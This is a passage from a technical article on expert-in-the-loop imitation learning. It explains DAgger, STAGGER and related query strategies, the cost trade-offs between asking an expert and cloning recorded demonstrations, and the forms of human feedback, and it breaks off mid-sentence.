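# Expert-in-the-loop learning: when and how to request supervision while training an agent

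## What it means to ask an expert during training

In expert-in-the-loop learning, an agent that is still being trained can ask a more capable expert what to do. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. The expert may be a person, another program or a stronger model. Every answer takes time or money, so whoever builds the system has to decide how many questions the agent may ask and when it should ask them. The field draws on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from examples of someone doing it, and on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label.

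### A robot arm and a cup

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, uses the running example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and set it down in a given place. At one point the gripper closes and misses the cup. A smaller version of the task, picking up a cup from a table, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The arm and its software are the *agent*. The agent's *state* at each step includes where the gripper is, whether it is open, and where the cup stands. A camera gives only a partial view of the state, since an image may show the cup's shape but leave its weight uncertain. The agent takes an action, such as moving left or closing the gripper, which leads to the next state. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that determines the action in each state, so π(s) is the action in state s. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and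 the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in it.

A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as 1 when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from reward alone, by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more of it. On a real robot arm, each attempt takes time and energy and wears the equipment, as Gao and colleagues point out. Often a person also has to supervise or put things back afterwards.

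An *expert*, meaning whoever or whatever answers the learner's requests, can shorten the search. Some papers say mentor or teacher instead, and the usual word for a program or an idealised answerer is *oracle*. For example, the expert might be a technician with a joystick, or an oracle such as a planning program that reads the cup's exact position out of a simulator. One request for supervision is a *query*. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) defines the simplest kind, the action query, in which the learner presents a state s and the expert returns the action it would take there, π\*(s). The paper scores the result by *regret*, the expected total reward of the expert's policy minus that of the learner's. The aim is a small regret after as few queries as possible.

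### Copying recordings, and where it goes wrong

A builder can also use an expert without querying them during training. The technician picks up the cup fifty times, the system records each state and the action taken in it, and a standard supervised-learning program fits a policy to these pairs. This method, called *behaviour cloning*, is simple and often works.

Its weakness is that a good technician rarely fumbles, so the recordings show almost nothing but good positions. Suppose the cloned policy picks the wrong action on one step in a hundred along the technician's usual route. If the errors are independent, a task of a hundred steps will contain at least one error in about 63% of attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After the first error, the gripper may be somewhere the technician never went, where the 99% accuracy no longer applies. A second error is then more likely, and it may carry the arm further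 off. This problem came up as early as the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. Human drivers stay close to the middle of the road, so their driving gave the network no examples of how to get back there.

This is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations seen in training and those the agent later meets. Here the agent's own actions produce the shift. Cloning minimizes average error over the states the expert visits, but the builder needs a low average error over the *learner-visited states*, which depend on the policy being trained. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound and that in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

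More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off anywhere. With cloning, falls per lap did not decrease as the human expert supplied more laps, because the laps were all much alike and none showed a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching the obstacle, so the data had no example of what to do right next to it.

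### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. It lets the learner make mistakes, then asks the expert what to do in the states those mistakes lead to.

1. The expert performs the task, and the system records states and actions, as in cloning.
2. A supervised-learning program fits a policy to all the data collected so far.
3. The learner runs that policy and records the states it visits.
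4. The expert labels every one of those states with the action it would have taken there.
5. The new pairs join the old data, and the loop returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds the builder keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

In step 3, the builder may let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, when a weak learner would otherwise reach states that a better one will never see. In practice, the version in which the learner acts alone from the second round on often performed best.

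A toy example shows what the loop requires. A gripper slides along a rail with positions numbered from 0 to 6, and the cup stands at 4. The state is the gripper's position and whether it is open or closed. The possible actions are left, right, open, close and lift, and lifting ends the episode. The learner copies the label of the nearest state in its data with the gripper in the same condition. The rail is slippery, so the gripper occasionally slides two positions instead of one.

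In round 1 the expert moves the gripper from 0 to 4, closes it and lifts the cup, which gives six labelled states. Cloning would train on these alone. In round 2 the learner controls the gripper, which slips at position 3 and lands on 5. Position 5 was never recorded, so the learner uses the label from the nearest recorded position, 4, and closes the gripper without the cup. It then makes a second mistake by lifting the empty gripper, because the only recorded state with a closed gripper has the label "lift". The expert labels all six states of the attempt, with "right" for the first four, "left" for position 5, and "open" for position 5 with the gripper closed. In round 3 the same slip happens, but the learner moves left, closes the gripper and lifts the cup. The expert labels these seven states too, and every label matches what the learner did.

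| Round | Who acts | Positions visited | Labels | Labels for new states | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 (closed) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Learner | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 (closed) | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | Learner | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 4 (closed) | 7 | 0 | 19 |

The expert has given 19 labels for eight distinct states. In this tiny world, a learner that requested labels only for unfamiliar states would have needed eight. In a real system, repeated labels have some use because they give more weight to the states the learner actually reaches. "Unfamiliar" is also much harder to define for a camera image than for a position on a rail. Still, the loop cannot skip a question, so the expert has to label every state the learner visits, however ordinary.

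On the kart track, each round was one lap and produced about 1,000 labels. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. Those fifteen rounds took roughly 15,000 labels, which at five steering decisions a second is about fifty minutes of labelled driving, an amount a patient person can manage. Mario took 5,000 labels a round for twenty rounds, and its expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, reports that DAgger's expert has usually been another algorithm, because labelling every sample would be too much work for a person, at least in robotics.

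### The decisions a builder has to make

DAgger fixes in advance nearly every choice that the designer of an expert-in-the-loop system might want to make, and relaxing any one of them raises a design question.

Whether to ask the expert depends on what the recordings already cover. If the technician's fifty grasps include a few slips and recoveries, questions may add little.

DAgger requests the correct action, but *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists other kinds of input that a person can give while an agent learns: a judgment of what it just did, a preference between actions, or a full demonstration. Someone who lacks the skill to steer a robot arm can often still judge whether its grasp is good.

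Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave learners in two simulated tasks a fixed amount of advice and found that its effect on learning also depended on when they received it. The *query policy*, or gate, is the rule that decides at each step whether to ask the expert. DAgger, for example, asks at every step. The *query budget* is the number or share of steps on which the learner may ask.

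The expert, rather than the learner, can decide when to provide supervision. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant of DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit. Each period of expert control is called an *intervention*. The person does not have to label every state, but must keep watching the robot.

A learner can use an expert's answers in more than one way. A cloning program treats them as correct and imitates them. In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the learner took the advised action and then used the reward to evaluate it, treating advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration". An answer that turns out badly does less lasting harm when the learner uses it this second way.

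To test whether an agent's questions were worth asking, Judah and colleagues sensibly compare the agent with one trained on full demonstrations. N demonstrations of T steps each require N · T queries, and a learner that chooses its own questions should match the resulting policy with far fewer. Comparing the learner with an agent that had no expert would make almost any query policy look good.

### How the field got here

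Active learning began with problems in which the examples do not depend on the learner, such as sorting photographs. Unlabelled examples are plentiful but labels are expensive, so the program requests labels for the examples that would improve it most, often those for which its predictions are least certain. For some classes of problem, this exponentially reduces the number of labels needed.

Active learning does not carry over directly to an agent that acts. It needs a supply of typical examples to choose from, and here those are the states the expert would visit, which the learner cannot see without using the expert's time. Judah and colleagues give the example of a program learning to ride a bicycle. If it looks for states where it is uncertain, it will tend to ask about a bicycle that is already falling. No action can prevent the crash by then, so the program learns nothing from the answer,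 and a human expert would soon tire of such questions.

Jeffery Clouse studied asking for help in reinforcement learning in his doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). His learner kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and he measured its confidence in a state by the gap between the highest and lowest of these estimates. A small gap may mean that the learner has not yet found out which action is best, or that all the actions are about equally good and asking would not help. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012), Torrey and Taylor refer to Clouse's research as the "Ask-For-Help work" and borrow its test bed, a maze of 20 by 20 cells. They compute the same gap from a fully trained teacher's estimates, where it indicates how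 much the choice of action matters.

Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso brought confidence-based requests to learning from demonstration in 2007. In the full version of their method, *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, the learner runs its policy until its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold. It then pauses, requests a demonstration, updates the policy and continues from the same state. The learner needed fewer demonstrations this way than when a human teacher chose them. The threshold is the weak point, because when Judah and colleagues tested the automatic rule for setting it, the outcome depended heavily on the learner's initial data.

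DAgger followed in 2011 for a different purpose. Ross and colleagues wanted a policy with guaranteed performance on the states it visits itself, and were not trying to reduce the number of labels. Judah and colleagues wrote that DAgger queries the expert "quite aggressively". In 2014 they combined the two lines of research and proved for the first time that a learner that chooses its questions can need fewer expert labels than one that watches complete demonstrations. The proof assumes a simulator in which the learner can try out its policy before deciding what to ask.

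Roboticists are still working on the problems that DAgger was meant to solve. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) is motivated by the mismatch and compounding errors of cloned policies. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) studies robots that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements, and identifies the timing of expert takeovers as a key factor in how much a policy improves.

### The expert that theory assumes

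The field inherited its methods from active learning, along with the assumptions that the expert is always right, is always available and needs the same effort to answer every question. These assumptions make proofs possible and experiments easy to compare. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020), for instance, treats a question to the teacher as an extra action the agent can take in any state for a fixed penalty. Judah and colleagues consider only helpful experts who always give the same answer in a given state.

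None of the three assumptions holds in practice. Montagne, Preux and Delepoulle, in *Introducing interactive help for reinforcement learners*, warned early on that the help people give "cannot be expected to be perfect", and Torrey and Taylor deliberately used teachers that had trained for only 20 episodes, well short of mastery. Human experts are not always available, because they may have other work to do or may have been labelling near-identical images for an hour. Some answers also take longer than others. The technician can say "move left" in a second, but may need a minute's thought and a closer look to choose the best grip on a wet cup with a broken handle.

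The failures also tend to occur together. Hard questions take longer to answer and are more likely to get a wrong answer or none, and a learner that asks whenever it is unsure may send the expert many hard questions.

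## Deciding whether asking is worth its cost

An expert can spend an hour recording demonstrations or answering the agent's questions. Older theory favours questions on long tasks, because the errors of a policy cloned from recordings compound. Newer results have narrowed that advantage, which now depends mostly on how serious a mistake is and how much longer it takes the expert to answer a question than to record a step.

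### How losses grow with the horizon

Suppose a task has T steps, each worth up to one point, and a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of the expert's usual route. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first error and loses all the points it could still have earned, about T/2 on average. It has T chances to make that error, so the expected loss can reach about εT²/2, which quadruples when T doubles. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the expected loss can reach about 20 of the 200 points.

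For DAgger, ε is the error rate on learner-visited states, so the learner makes about εT errors per episode. If no error lowers the score by more than μ points, the total loss is at most μεT. With μ = 4, this bound is 0.8 points, and it doubles when the horizon doubles. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) still lists this change from quadratic to linear growth as a benefit of the method.

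The number μ is the task's *recoverability*, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it formally. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect when the agent takes action a in state s and the expert makes every later decision. Then

μ = max [Q(s, π\*(s)) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over all states, actions and steps, and negative differences count as zero. It lies between 0 and R, the largest total reward that an episode can bring. The name is slightly misleading, since a *small* μ means that mistakes are easy to repair. A gripper that slides past the cup loses a step or two. A gripper that knocks the cup off the table may lose the whole episode, and because μ is a maximum, one such possibility anywhere in the task raises it to R. If R = T, DAgger's bound is then quadratic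 too.

Few builders can compute μ, because that requires knowing the expert's expected reward in every state. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) estimates a looser quantity by running the learner's own policy forward in a learned model of the environment and checking whether the simulated path returns to expert-like behaviour. It uses the result to decide where the agent should explore.

### The case for recordings

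Foster and colleagues showed that the error from behavior cloning does not have to grow quadratically with the number of steps. Their main result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in a given state and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The result is strongest when the learner uses one policy for all steps, as almost every practical system does.

The proof uses the probability ρ that the learner's action differs from the expert's at least once in an episode. Until the first difference, learner and expert follow the same route, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control. Distribution shift therefore doesn't affect the calculation. The learner loses nothing in an episode with no difference and at most R in any other episode, so the regret is at most R · ρ.

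Recordings can make ρ small. A policy with ρ = 0.05 would agree with all of 100 recorded episodes only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the learner chooses among B candidate policies, n recorded episodes will very probably rule out every candidate whose ρ is much above log B / n. The regret of a policy that fits them all is therefore at most about

R · log B / n.

The bound depends on the horizon T only through R. If each step earns at most one point, R = T and the bound is linear in the horizon, like DAgger's. The classical argument does not give this result because it treats the error rate ε as fixed, whereas longer recordings make smaller error rates detectable.

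A real training run seldom fits its data perfectly. If the program minimises the number of wrong actions and stops slightly short of the optimum, the extra factor of T can come back. Foster and colleagues therefore use the *logarithmic loss*, which equals −log p when the policy gave probability p to the expert's action. With this loss, a small training error adds only a small multiple of R to the regret. Most practical cloning programs for discrete actions already use it, as does ordinary language-model training.

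If the builder counts episodes, an interactive method cannot do better in general. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, in which every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times T/n after n episodes, even if the expert labels every state the learner visits. Interaction can still help if the learner has a separate policy for each step, because log B then grows with T and DAgger's bound has μ in place of R. If the expert acts randomly, the required number of episodes can be quadratic in the horizon, with or without interaction.

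They tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure must walk right, and on the Atari shooting game Beamrider. In each, they trained a fresh copy of the expert's neural network on recorded episodes, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and scaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. Regret hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data. Regret rose with the horizon in a third test, in which a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Longer strings need a more complex policy, which the theory accounts for through B.

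These experiments show that cloning can work on long tasks, but Foster and colleagues did not run an interactive method alongside it, so they do not show whether cloning uses an expert's time as well as asking would. The learner also had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. A robot with one camera may not be able to represent the policy of a person with two eyes and a sense of touch. Ross and colleagues' linear kart controller probably could not represent its human driver's policy, which may be another reason extra laps did not help.

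Foster and colleagues give an example of how asking can help when the expert is hard to copy. In a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the right response to a bad first action is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can skip the rule and learn the repair in only a handful of episodes. They admit the example is contrived, but robots often face something similar. For instance, learning to regrasp a cup can be easier than learning to match a person's first grasp.

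The case for recordings also weakens when the expert makes random errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose intended action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step. The learner aims to match the expert without the errors. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows like (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, because an early error spoils the rest of the recording. With η = 0.05 and T = 200, only about one recording in 28,500 is free of errors. A learner that asks about its own states avoids this problem, since a wrong answer spoils one label and does not send the episode off course. The number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with T.

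The experiments fit the theory fairly well. In one, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate sums. With a clean expert, the model learned fastest by cloning. When the expert had a 20% chance of error at each token, the model learned nothing by cloning, but it reached perfect accuracy with a method that queried the expert about the model's own most probable outputs. Two standard interactive methods also failed, so querying the expert was not enough by itself. On a set of school mathematics problems, every interactive method beat cloning, even with the cleaner teacher. The student was about a quarter of the teacher's size, so it may not have been able to copy the teacher exactly.

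### Counting labels

Foster and colleagues' lower bound counts an episode as one unit, whether the expert labels one of its states or all of them. For a person who has to supply the labels, the difference matters a great deal. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, which they revised in December 2025, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per episode:

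1. The learner runs its current policy for one episode.
2. It picks one of the visited states at random, with equal probability for each.
3. The expert gives the correct action for that state.
4. The learner updates its policy with the logarithmic loss and starts again.

After N questions the algorithm has produced N policies. To act, it picks one of them at random for each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

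μT · (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

After N labels, the average probability of a wrong action at a randomly chosen state that the learner visits is around log B / N. Multiplying by T gives the expected number of errors per episode. Each error reduces performance by at most μ, so multiplying by μ gives the bound. The proof again assumes a consistent expert whose policy the learner can represent.

This is consistent with the earlier lower bound. When μ = 1 and R = T, cloning and STAGGER both have a bound of about T · log B / n after n episodes, but cloning has used nT recorded actions and STAGGER only n labels. Neighbouring states in an episode are similar, so most of the labels DAgger collects add little, and STAGGER skips them.

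A label given on request usually costs more than a recorded step, however. A technician who is steering a robot produces several state-action pairs a second without thinking about them. The same technician needs time to take in an unfamiliar scene and decide what to do. Let C be the cost of one requested label divided by the cost of one recorded pair. For the price of N labels, a builder can record CN pairs, which make CN/T episodes. Leaving out constants and the δ term, the two bounds are

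- asking: μT · log B / N
- cloning: RT · log B / (CN)

The bound for asking is R/(μC) times better. Asking therefore has the stronger guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

Suppose a task has a horizon of 200 steps, earns up to one point per step (R = 200) and has μ = 4. The technician records five pairs a second, so an episode takes 40 seconds. Answering a question takes two seconds, so C = 10. The builder has 67 minutes of the technician's time, and the learner chooses among about 22,000 candidate policies, which makes log B about 10. The technician can use that time to record 100 episodes, which gives a bound on cloning's regret of 200 · 10 / 100 = 20 points, or to answer 2,000 questions, which gives a bound for asking of 4 · 200 · 10 / 2,000 = 4 points. Slower answers reduce this advantage, and at C = 50 the two bounds are equal.

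| Seconds per answer | C | Answers in 67 minutes | Bound for asking | Bound for cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,000 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 40 | 20 |

If one mistake can ruin an episode, μ is 200 and the break-even point drops to C = 1. At two seconds per answer, the bound for asking is then 200 points, which guarantees nothing.

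These figures are upper bounds. Either method may do far better than its bound, and the one with the worse bound may still perform better. The ratio R/μ is most useful as a rough check. If answers take ten times as long as recorded steps, asking is worth trying when the ratio is 50, but when it is 2 the builder needs some other reason to ask.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the robot, which Li and Zhang treat as zero. STAGGER needs a new episode for every label, so 2,000 labels take 2,000 episodes of 40 seconds, or 22 hours of robot time. Labelling 50 states per episode would cut this to 27 minutes. Li and Zhang suggest such batches as a compromise and cite earlier work in which batches did about as well as single labels.

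### What happened in simulation

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated bodies learning to move: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Episodes had 1,000 steps, the expert was a trained neural network, and each method ran ten times. With C = 1, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to reach a given score, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gain was larger on the harder tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, than on Ant and Hopper.

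A variant in which the expert labelled every state in an episode needed many more labels than STAGGER on Ant and HalfCheetah, and it often did worse than cloning. An untrained policy soon gets into a useless position, but episodes in these tasks usually run to the end anyway, so the expert labels hundreds of states that a competent policy would never visit. Hopper and Walker2D end the episode when the body falls over, and the variant came closer to STAGGER on those tasks.

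The results support spreading labels over many episodes. They are weaker evidence about cost, because the expert was a program that answers instantly and Li and Zhang chose the value of C rather than measuring it. A builder with a human expert has to measure C, for instance by timing twenty answers and comparing that time with a few minutes of recording.

### Starting from recordings and then asking

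A learner that begins with questions has a *cold start* problem, because its first policies are so poor that they rarely reach the states where advice would be useful. But recordings alone cover little beyond the expert's route. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER combines recordings with questions. In the theoretical version, the learner discards every candidate policy that disagrees with the recordings and runs STAGGER on the rest. In the experiments, it trains by cloning first and then switches to questions.

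WARM-STAGGER, which combines cloning from recordings with STAGGER, is provably not much worse than the better of the two alone, though the part of the guarantee that compares it with cloning can be looser than cloning's own bound. It can also beat both by a wide margin, as in an example where an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. A wrong step on the edge is fatal. Now and then the agent drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong step takes it to a rest area, and it stays there until it learns the way out. The expert never enters the rest area, so no recording shows how to leave it. A cloned policy gets stuck there unless it has learned nearly the whole slope. STAGGER keeps falling off the edge before it has learned to walk along it. WARM-STAGGER learns to walk along the edge from recordings, and when it ends up in the rest area, it asks the expert how to leave.

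In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, WARM-STAGGER clearly outperformed both other methods at the same total cost when it had 800 recorded pairs. With 200 recorded pairs, WARM-STAGGER still had to explore the edge first and kept falling.

The advantage was smaller on the four locomotion tasks. Li and Zhang gave each method the same budget, and WARM-STAGGER used recordings for an eighth, a quarter or half of its labels. At C = 1 it performed about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. At C = 2 it beat both alternatives on all four tasks when the share of recordings suited the task. A builder would not know the best share in advance, so a sensible procedure is to record until the cloned policy can get through most of an episode, and then start asking.

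### Asking on only some steps

STAGGER picks its question at random, so it may well ask about a state the learner has already mastered. In *selective sampling*, a branch of active learning, examples arrive one at a time and the learner decides immediately whether to request a label. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) shows when a learner can skip questions this way and keep its guarantee.

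In the simplest case there are two actions, left and right. A number f(s) between −1 and 1 describes the expert's leaning in state s. At 1 the expert always answers "right", at −1 always "left", and at 0 the two answers are equally likely. The absolute value of f(s) is the expert's *margin*. The learner estimates f(s) from the answers so far and computes Δ(s), the largest difference between that estimate and the value given by any other model that still fits those answers reasonably well. It asks the expert whenever the absolute value of its estimate is at most Δ(s).

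Suppose the estimate is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2. The true value lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the expert prefers "right", and asking would not change the learner's choice. If the estimate is 0.1 with the same Δ, the true value may be negative or positive, since it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the learner asks. As long as the true model stays among those that fit, the learner picks the expert's preferred action every time it does not ask, so skipped questions add nothing to the regret.

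How many questions remain depends on the expert and on the learner's models. For single decisions, the number is at most about

M(ε) + d · log B / ε²,

for whatever threshold ε makes the total smallest. M(ε) counts the decisions on which the expert's margin is ε or less. The learner may have to ask about all of these, because even a good estimate does not settle them. The number d, called the *eluder dimension*, measures how long a series of states can go on surprising the learner, with the answers about earlier states leaving the next one open. For linear models, d is about the number of parameters. For some other model classes it is enormous, and Sekhari and colleagues prove that in such cases no algorithm can both ask little and keep its regret low.

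Full episodes raise a further problem, because a learner's mistakes can lead to states where the expert is also unsure. A driving instructor who knows what to do on an ordinary road may have no clear answer in the middle of a skid. In Sekhari and colleagues' bound for episodes, M(ε) counts only the undecided states on the expert's own route, so the instructor's uncertainty in a skid does not weaken the guarantee as long as the instructor's own driving avoids skids.

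If the expert's margin on that route is always above some fixed ε, the total number of questions levels off, apart from logarithmic terms, however long training continues, while DAgger's number of labels grows with every episode. But the guarantee is weak for short training runs. With T = 200, ε = 0.5, d = 10 and log B = 10, the bound for episodes is about 16 million questions, which DAgger would take 80,000 episodes to reach.

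In practice the savings come much sooner. Sekhari and colleagues tested an approximate version on Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner needed more rounds than DAgger to reach top performance but asked far fewer questions. The exact rule is impractical for neural networks because the learner would have to search through every model that still fits the data. The test version instead used a few steps of extra training before each decision, a shortcut the proof does not cover.

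### When recordings or reward are the better purchase

Recordings are usually better if C is above R/μ. This happens when an expert performs fluently but is slow to judge a frozen scene, and when one mistake can end an episode. An expert who stands by to prevent irreparable mistakes may still be worth having, but for safety rather than for efficient learning. Recordings are also better if the expert is consistent, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and every practice run is slow or wears out the equipment.

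Better recordings can provide some of the information an agent would otherwise get by asking the expert. Sriraman and colleagues mention DART, which disturbs the expert's actions during recording so that the data include recoveries from small errors. The expert only has to perform the task, and nobody has to label anything afterwards.

A cloned policy that fails does not always need more answers from an expert. Gao and colleagues advise builders to check whether the data cover the situations where the policy fails, whether its input includes enough of the recent past, and whether the training choices were sound. If the data already cover those situations well, more answers of the same kind are unlikely to fix the failures.

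Asking an expert for supervision can add training time even when the expert is a program. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of learned methods for planning and allocation problems, compared several kinds of expert, with and without interaction. Interaction led to better solutions with every expert and helped most when the expert had full information. With one of the other experts, it more than doubled the training time. A builder with little time for training might therefore prefer to use recorded demonstrations.

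Learning from reward alone makes sense when success is easy to measure, attempts use few resources and do no harm, and the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. It is also the natural choice when the expert is not good enough, because cloning, STAGGER and WARM-STAGGER are all designed to match the expert. Li and Zhang name this as a limitation of their approach. But the agent has to be able to earn some reward. Gao and colleagues report that recorded human demonstrations made it possible to solve tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods they compared failed. On such tasks, a few recordings can help the agent earn some reward, and it can then improve without the expert.

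## Choosing what to ask for and how to use the answer

DAgger and STAGGER request the correct action for a single state. An expert can also take over for a few seconds, demonstrate a whole episode, compare two attempts, give a score or explain what went wrong. These forms of feedback differ in what information they provide and how much of the expert's time they take. Even good feedback may help little if the learner trains on it badly.

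### Six forms of answer

| Form | What the technician does | What the learner gets | Usual route into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action label | Looks at one frozen scene and says "open" | The right action in one state | Supervised learning |
| Takeover | Steers for a few seconds after a missed grasp | A short run of states and actions, often a way out of trouble | Supervised or reinforcement learning |
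| Demonstration | Does the whole task from a given start | One complete, successful route | Supervised or reinforcement learning |
| Comparison | Watches two attempts and picks the better one | Which attempt deserves more reward | Reward model |
| Score | Watches one attempt and gives it 7 out of 10 | Roughly how good the attempt was | Reward model |
| Explanation | Says "a tilted grip is bad" | A judgment that covers many states | Reward model |

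A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict the expert's judgments. Its output replaces the reward in reinforcement learning, and the learner still has to find good actions by itself. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a system for collecting human feedback, can use demonstrations to train a reward model that gives the demonstrated behaviour the highest reward, or to train the policy directly.

With five possible actions, a label carries at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits of information. A comparison carries at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3. A demonstration of 200 steps could carry hundreds of bits, but most of its steps are predictable. If the learner already gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at every step, the demonstration carries about 20 bits on average. Nine labels could carry as much if they came from states where the learner gave all five actions equal probability.

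Comparisons are the standard form of feedback for language models, and roboticists use them too. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B as

P(A preferred) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)).

R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two attempts according to the reward model, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With β = 1 and a difference of one point, the person picks the better attempt 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's choices more probable.

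Some pairs of attempts are much more useful to compare than others. The expected information gain from a question is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's true preferences. Two identical attempts score zero, because even someone with clear preferences can only guess between them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) shows that an older selection rule can choose such pairs, while a rule based on information gain avoids them. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) finds that the information gain rule also tends to choose questions people can answer confidently. It also derives a rule for stopping when the expected value of another answer no longer exceeds the burden of asking.

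Demonstrations and comparisons work well together because a demonstration gives a rough idea of the whole task and a comparison can settle one detail. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), simulated people gave a robot arm one demonstration and then ten comparisons. The arm learned more about the task from both than from the demonstration alone.

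The evidence on explanations is promising, but it comes from simulated feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a value for a group of similar states and actions. They trained reward models on six forms of simulated feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 answers of each form. Explanations generally led to the best policies, though demonstrations did better in Swimmer, a simulated swimming body. But a program produced the explanations by averaging the true reward over each group. No person could supply 10,000 such averages, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful a person's explanations would be.

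### What an answer costs a person

Judging an agent's behavior seems easier for an expert than demonstrating what to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person giving a demonstration must first imagine a sequence of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as generally easier to give than ratings, although each comparison conveys little information.

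Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured the effort and found a different order. Half of their 144 participants worked on landing a simulated spacecraft, and the other half worked on captions for photographs. In the landing task, each person flew the craft with the keyboard, gave recorded flights a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two flights, and marked the best part of a flight with a slider. Comparisons took significantly longer than flying or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people were less confident in them. Marking the best part took longest. Participants rated it the hardest and most frustrating, and they liked flying best.

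One reason may be that a comparison requires watching two videos, while a practised pilot can fly without much deliberation. Flying still took attention. When participants also had to press a key each time a circle turned pink, they reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up. The craft had only four controls and each form had only five questions, so the ranking could well change with a seven-jointed arm or after an hour of work. In the caption task, people preferred thumbs feedback.

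The workload a question places on a person also depends on earlier questions. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a robot that feeds people and can ask them how to pick up unfamiliar food. It predicts the workload of a question from the types and timing of questions, using data from a study that included 14 people with mobility limitations.

In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022) let the learner choose both the form and the content of each question. For each form, the learner finds the question with the highest expected information gain and divides that gain by the logarithm of the form's cost. It then asks the question with the highest ratio. They set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgment.

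With equal costs, the program usually requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. With the assigned costs, it asked many more yes-or-no questions. On average across four simulated problems, it learned more accurate rewards than programs restricted to one form of question or to a fixed order. It did especially well when every question had to start from the same state, so that a second demonstration would nearly repeat the first. The teacher was simulated, though, and the cost rule is lenient, because the logarithm reduces a demonstration's cost from four times that of a yes-or-no answer to 1.9 times. A builder who has timed the answers could divide by the time itself instead of its logarithm.

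### Training on the answers

The simplest rule, as in DAgger, adds each new state and action to the dataset. With the logarithmic loss, training then minimises

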